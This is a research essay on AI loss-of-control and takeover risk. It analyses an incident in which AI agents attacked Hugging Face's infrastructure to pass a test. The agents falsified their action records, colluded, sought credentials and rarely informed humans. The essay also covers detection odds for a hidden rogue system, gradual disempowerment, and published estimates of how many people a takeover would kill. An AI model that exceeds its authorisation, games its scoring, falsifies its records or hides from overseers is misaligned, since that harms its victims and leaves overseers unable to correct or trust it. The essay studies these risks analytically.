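People regained control in both the July attack and the September episode, and nothing like a takeover followed. This supports the claim that losing control need not end in catastrophe, at least for systems like these. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot".

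Counting incidents can't settle which of them is right. Even if each of 80 incidents had carried a 2 per cent chance of ending in a takeover, there would still have been a one in five chance of no takeover. The real risk in each was probably far lower, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than take over. For the same reason, we can learn little from the incidents about what would happen if a system did try to take over.

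The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 named two requirements for a serious loss of control. AIs would need a much greater ability to undermine human control than systems had at the time, and they would have to use it. The July agents met both requirements on a small scale, and their aim was trivial. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Nearly all were seeking information about the scoring software, but 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This fits Karnofsky's argument that control is useful for almost any aim.

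The agents rarely tried to hide from people, but they worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small-scale fakes. These were meant to deceive the scoring software, but people read the same records. An AI trying to take over could use such methods to stay hidden until resistance was useless. It wouldn't appear in any list of incidents, because the lists contain only what people have discovered.

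Even the investigation depended on AI, because there was too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. It probably didn't, but investigators of a more serious incident would have the same problem with a more capable model.

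### What the agents did about one another, and about people

The July attack is also evidence about whether AIs would collude. Finnveden expected misaligned AIs to find ways of communicating, and these agents did so without a prior plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent pressed another to sacrifice its chances, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". Agents running on the two models worked together, but both models came from OpenAI, so Demski's point about AIs with similar training may explain some of this cooperation.

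Davidson had hoped that at least one group of AIs would inform on the rest. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. But OpenAI hadn't offered the agents a reward for informing, and they knew of no easy way to report, so Davidson's proposal remains untested. Giving agents a simple way to report one another would be an easy first step.

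The agents' concern for other people's interests had little effect. Many recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had authorised, yet more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined in. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. These few cases look a little like slight care, since the agents held back when they had other ways to pursue their aim. Laboratory tests have found similar restraint in some models. It is equally hard in both settings to know whether the restraint would last if the AI had much more to gain.

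### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control gradually, without a break-in to investigate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, without any openly hostile system. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs do this work more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to use them, and people lose the influence that came from being needed.

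A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend some of its profits lobbying against limits on AI, and a government that depends on those profits has less reason to resist.

People might grow richer even as they lose control. Suppose people control 99 per cent of all spending at first and their spending grows by 2 per cent a year, while spending by AIs starts at 1 per cent of the total and grows by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years, people still control 79 per cent. After 40 years they control only 13 per cent, even though they spend more than twice as much as they did at the start. It would be hard to say in which year they had lost control, and someone who looked only at living standards wouldn't see a problem.

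But the slow route could still kill people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. Many small disruptions can also weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Who dies would depend on who owned the AIs and whether the owners shared what the AIs produced. People in poor countries with no AI companies to tax would probably be in the most danger.

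Much of this would fall outside Greenblatt's definition of a takeover, because in the slow route AIs gain much of their power through honest trade. So an estimate of takeover deaths doesn't count people who starve because nobody needs their work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming, sometimes implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is doubtful because people who lose their jobs can still vote for a while, and they can strike, riot or block the building of data centres. AI depends on long supply chains, so serious unrest could slow its progress. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, and they call for international coordination and regulation to prevent it. If people resist, a gradual scenario may stop being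 peaceful, because the governments and companies that depend on AI would have to decide whether to suppress the resistance.

Loyal AIs could also warn people about what was happening and help them organise. The gradual scenario therefore needs an explanation of why the warnings wouldn't work, and competition is a plausible one. A company may automate even if its AI warns that automation will eventually leave everyone powerless, because its rivals will automate anyway.

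### Time to recover, or time to grow

A partial loss of control gives people time to respond, but it also gives the AI time to gain power. A hidden rogue system that started with a thousandth of the world's AI computing power and doubled in size every month would match all the rest combined after about ten months, if the rest stayed the same size. If investigators had a 20 per cent chance of finding it each month, it would have an 11 per cent chance of getting that far undetected. If the monthly chance of detection were 5 per cent, that figure would rise to 60 per cent. A rogue system that grew more slowly than the AIs under human control would become less dangerous with time.

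The July agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, yet the company found the last version of the model only ten days after the alert of 19 July. Even finding a rogue system might not be enough to stop it. If it had copies in twenty countries, twenty governments would have to agree to remove them, and some might prefer to keep the copies for their own use, as governments do in the scenario about competing AIs.

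The speed of a recovery may also depend on whether people have AIs they can use. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because the data looked like a hacking attempt. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is encouraging for people who expect loyal AIs to help with defence, but defenders would have to work at human speed if the only AIs good enough for the job were on the attackers' side.

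Switching an AI off also becomes harder as people come to rely on it. OpenAI could stop the July model with little effect on anyone outside the company because it was a research prototype. If AIs ran hospitals, food deliveries and an army's defences, switching them all off could kill many people, and a government might reasonably hesitate even if it suspected them of plotting. Regaining control could therefore become extremely damaging, and eventually impossible, even if the AIs did nothing hostile.

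Time therefore helps people most early on, while they own the machines and can still manage without AI. Later, even a takeover attempt that people defeated could kill millions. But early warnings are easy to dismiss because they tend to look minor. OpenAI's staff saw agents evading their restrictions in late May, late June and early July. They let the tests continue after the June alert and restarted them within three days of the July crash.

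## Estimates of how many people would die

Most well-known estimates of AI extinction risk give the chance that AI will kill everyone by some date. Far fewer people have estimated how many would die if misaligned AIs took over. The two most explicit estimates are about 50 per cent and 89 per cent, and they differ partly because they seem to be based on different ideas of what counts as a takeover.

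### How Greenblatt arrives at half

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt first considers whether people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them. If they had one, he sees a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would save people from industrial expansion.

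He then cuts the 20 per cent to about 15, because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care far more than slightly, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources. He also adjusts for the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

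The table adds Greenblatt's other two causes of death. He gives every figure except the 7 per cent, which is based on the assumption that when AIs want to kill people but don't kill everyone, they kill about 70 per cent of people. That share is taken from what his figures imply for the comparable outcomes of industrial expansion.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
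|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 4% | About 7% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die from all causes combined. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of humanity.

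He doesn't show how he gets the 35 per cent, but the table's last column leads to the same total. If the three causes are independent, a person's chance of surviving all three is 0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75 = 0.49.

### Which inputs matter most

The same multiplication shows how much the answer depends on each cause. The alternative values below are invented.

| Change to Greenblatt's figures | Expected share of people who die |
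|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| No AI actively wants to kill people | 48% |
| AIs that want to kill people kill 14% instead of 7% | 55% |
| The takeover itself kills 5% instead of 25% | 38% |
| The takeover itself kills 75% instead of 25% | 84% |
| Industrial expansion kills 5% instead of 30% | 34% |
| Industrial expansion kills 90% instead of 30% | 93% |

Active malice adds little to the total unless it is much more likely than Greenblatt thinks. The other two causes can each change the total by tens of percentage points. Greenblatt's 25 per cent for the takeover itself is an average of very different possibilities, so it could easily be far too high or far too low.

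The figure for industrial expansion depends mainly on the 85 per cent. One commenter shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They gave about 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, 1 per cent to deals with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens. If the chance is 12.5 per cent and the motive is enough 85 per cent of the time, only 11 per cent of people survive industrial expansion. About 93 per cent then die overall, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even though only one number in Greenblatt's method has changed.

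### His later revisions

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the comments on the Redwood Research notes. He put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would lead them to do so at 75 per cent, assuming that the AI cares about such trades and that nobody offers more for a different outcome.

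If these two chances were independent, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one motive exists (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), almost exactly his original figure. But the 75 per cent applies only to AIs that care about trade. If 70 per cent of AIs do, the combined figure falls to 69 per cent. Greenblatt also agreed that the two motives are correlated, so when one is missing, the other is more likely to be missing too. If humans wouldn't rescue other civilisations after thinking it over, that would be evidence against both kindness in AIs and generosity from aliens.

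Greenblatt also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction to about 25 per cent. The second figure probably refers to industrial expansion as well, since his total for extinction was already 25 per cent. If so, and if his other estimates stay the same, the expected share of people killed is about 58 per cent and the chance of extinction is about 34 per cent. He didn't calculate a new total himself. He said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

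### Levin's 89 per cent

Levin replied to Greenblatt with a forecast in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions, only an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These chances add up to 100 per cent, so they include futures in which no AI takes over.

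Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if the first two groups are all takeovers and the third contains none. This is a reconstruction. The first group contributes 29 percentage points of deaths, and the second about 4 if it kills half of humanity on average:

(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 0.89

On this reading, Levin's figure leaves out takeovers that kill fewer than 1 per cent of people, while Greenblatt's definition includes them. If 10 of Levin's 63 points were takeovers that killed almost no one, the expected death toll given a takeover would be 33/47, or 70 per cent. If 29 of them were, it would be 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's. In that case, the two could agree on how likely every outcome is and still report very different numbers, because their figures cover different sets of takeovers.

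Levin says his estimate is arithmetically closer to Soares and Yudkowsky's but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. This makes sense if we count survivors. He expects 11 per cent of people to survive a takeover, which is between a fifth and a quarter of Greenblatt's figure but eleven times the figure of someone who expects 99 per cent to die.

### Why Levin expects nearly everyone to die, or hardly anyone

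Levin argues that industrial expansion could kill billions and leave others alive only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident. He thinks people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and that either they would beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

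This is a good argument against the idea that people would watch passively as factories destroyed the world. But resistance doesn't have to end in extermination, since an AI could destroy only the armies that opposed it. People who had already lost all power might also be unable to resist, as in AI 2027, and the AI could then move some of them to shelters and let the rest die.

He also argues that societies protect their members well until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive, but if those stop working, the death rate can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Levin expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence either to stop it early or to collapse completely. This is a good reason to expect few deaths from an attack that fails early and very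 many from one that succeeds. It doesn't show that deaths would continue until nearly everyone was dead, since an AI that only wanted to win could stop killing once the defences had collapsed.

Levin thinks few combinations of ability and intention would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. He compares this with aircraft accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill roughly half the passengers. He also suggests that an AI might soon be able to kill far more people than exist, just as humans went from being unable to destroy a city centre with a single weapon to being able to do it tens of thousands of times over within a few decades of Hiroshima.

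The comparison is weak because passengers share one aircraft, while humanity is spread across the world. Many of the worst disasters in history, including the Black Death and the epidemics in the Americas, killed a large share of a population but not all of it. The famine estimates for nuclear war also fall mostly between the extremes. Being able to kill everyone many times over also doesn't make an actor want to. The nuclear powers have had enormous destructive power for decades without using most of it.

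Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would carefully calculate what it would lose by sparing people. He says that when today's AIs defy humans, they are usually hallucinating, behaving psychotically or playing a knowingly malicious character. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world, so that it decides to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. This is a fair reason not to rely on the AI's calculations. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score, which was misguided but not irrational. An irrational AI would also be more likely to attack too soon and fail, and a failed attack is one of the likelier ways for an AI to kill an intermediate share of humanity.

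Levin is probably right that outcomes cluster more towards the extremes than a single figure of 50 per cent suggests. But the 8 per cent probability he gives to everything in between looks too low, because it has to cover nuclear wars, failed pandemics and AIs that stop killing once they have won.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence before the methods for controlling it are far better. They don't give an overall probability of doom. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call a single probability defeatist because it hides what people might do to prevent the disaster. They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. With a single number, someone who thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe could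 give the same answer as someone who thinks it can but won't.

Soares has been less certain that everyone would die than the book's title suggests. In 2023, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. Replying to Greenblatt in 2025, he said a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce people to something like zoo animals. He also doubted that an AI was more than 50 per cent likely to sell copies of people to aliens.

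In his best-known estimate, also from 2023, Christiano wrote under Soares's post that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50 per cent than 99 per cent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports two of his other guesses: a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 20 per cent includes deaths without a takeover, such as those from a war fought by humans with new weapons, so dividing it by the 22 per cent does not give the chance that a takeover would kill most people.

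In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without better alignment. "If that happens then most people could die", he added, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier estimate of 50 per cent, but "could" is too vague to show whether that estimate has changed.

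The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about the survival of the species. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that humanity survives past 2100 above 50 per cent, and perhaps at 80 per cent or more. But he thinks people would feel fairly content in most such futures, which suggests he is imagining a much gentler process than the takeovers Greenblatt has in mind.

### What surveys have asked

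Larger groups have also given estimates, but none of the surveys below asked how many people would die if AI took over. The oldest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the tournament's results for AI.

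The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group were domain experts, and the "sceptical" group were mainly superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. As a check, they also estimated the chance that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within five years.

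Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest results, from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

Two other recent surveys used much broader definitions of disaster. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which MIT Sloan dates to late 2025, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, assuming business as usual. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

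| Survey | Outcome | Median or reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Adversarial collaboration | AI-caused extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration | More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | Concerned 32%, sceptical 1% |
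| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Rapid progress 10%, slow progress 2% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or vast intangible harm, within five years | 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Meeting, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

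The tournament's experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was about five times as likely. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration also thought the death of most people was more likely than extinction or lasting collapse. These estimates are some evidence against Levin's view that middling outcomes are rare. But catastrophes short of extinction could still kill more than 99 per cent of people, and they needn't involve a takeover.

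The 2026 panel's figures aren't evidence that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panel was made up of different people, who gave estimates for particular speeds of progress. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 per cent chance of one related to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

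The Delphi figure is almost no use for estimating mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 21.5 per cent was the highest figure among the 24 risks, but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count towards it. Even the Delphi threshold for deaths, 1 million people, is about one eight-hundredth of the threshold in the other surveys, which is 10 per cent of humanity.

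The 25 per cent estimate from the February meeting combines outcomes that should be considered separately here. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant danger, while another thought losing control would probably lead to extinction. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views.

### Why the numbers can't simply be compared

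Newspapers often quote probabilities that are not conditional on a takeover. In September 2026, Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. If extinction could come only through a takeover, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would lead to it, Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of takeover above 40 per cent within ten years. His estimate would also be consistent with a lower chance of takeover if he thinks a takeover would be much deadlier than Greenblatt does.

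Axios also mentions a 25 per cent estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but his estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without anyone dying. Hubinger's estimate also depends on its deadline. Greenblatt imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years of a takeover, but counts extinction over 300 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to include a question about AI takeover in the adversarial collaboration but struggled to define takeover. Greenblatt told the researchers that their definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeover catastrophes he expected, because in most of them some people would survive and the economy would boom under AI control. A participant in that study can therefore give a low probability of existential catastrophe while thinking takeover quite likely.

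The estimates are also less independent than they look. Levin was replying to Greenblatt. Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent, but he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow, so his view adds little to the evidence on deaths. One participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that many others had stayed below 10 per cent because the background material presented estimates of about that size as the pessimistic view. About 95 per cent of the tournament's experts and superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 37 per cent or less. Some answers were below one in a million, and seven were exactly zero.

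Greenblatt found it "somewhat sad" that the forum's editors had featured his notes rather than something better. One reader wondered whether people should admit that they don't know enough to give a number. That goes too far, since the calculation shows which assumptions someone has to reject to expect very few or very many deaths. But the difference between 50 and 58 per cent isn't meaningful when a reasonable critic can change one input and get 93 per cent.

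No forecaster has a track record on this question, and a takeover could happen at most once. Superforecasters have earned their reputation by predicting events a few months or years away. The 2026 panel made some predictions that researchers can check soon. For example, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. Accurate forecasts of these losses would be some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about AI, but only weak evidence about whether an AI that had taken over would let people live.
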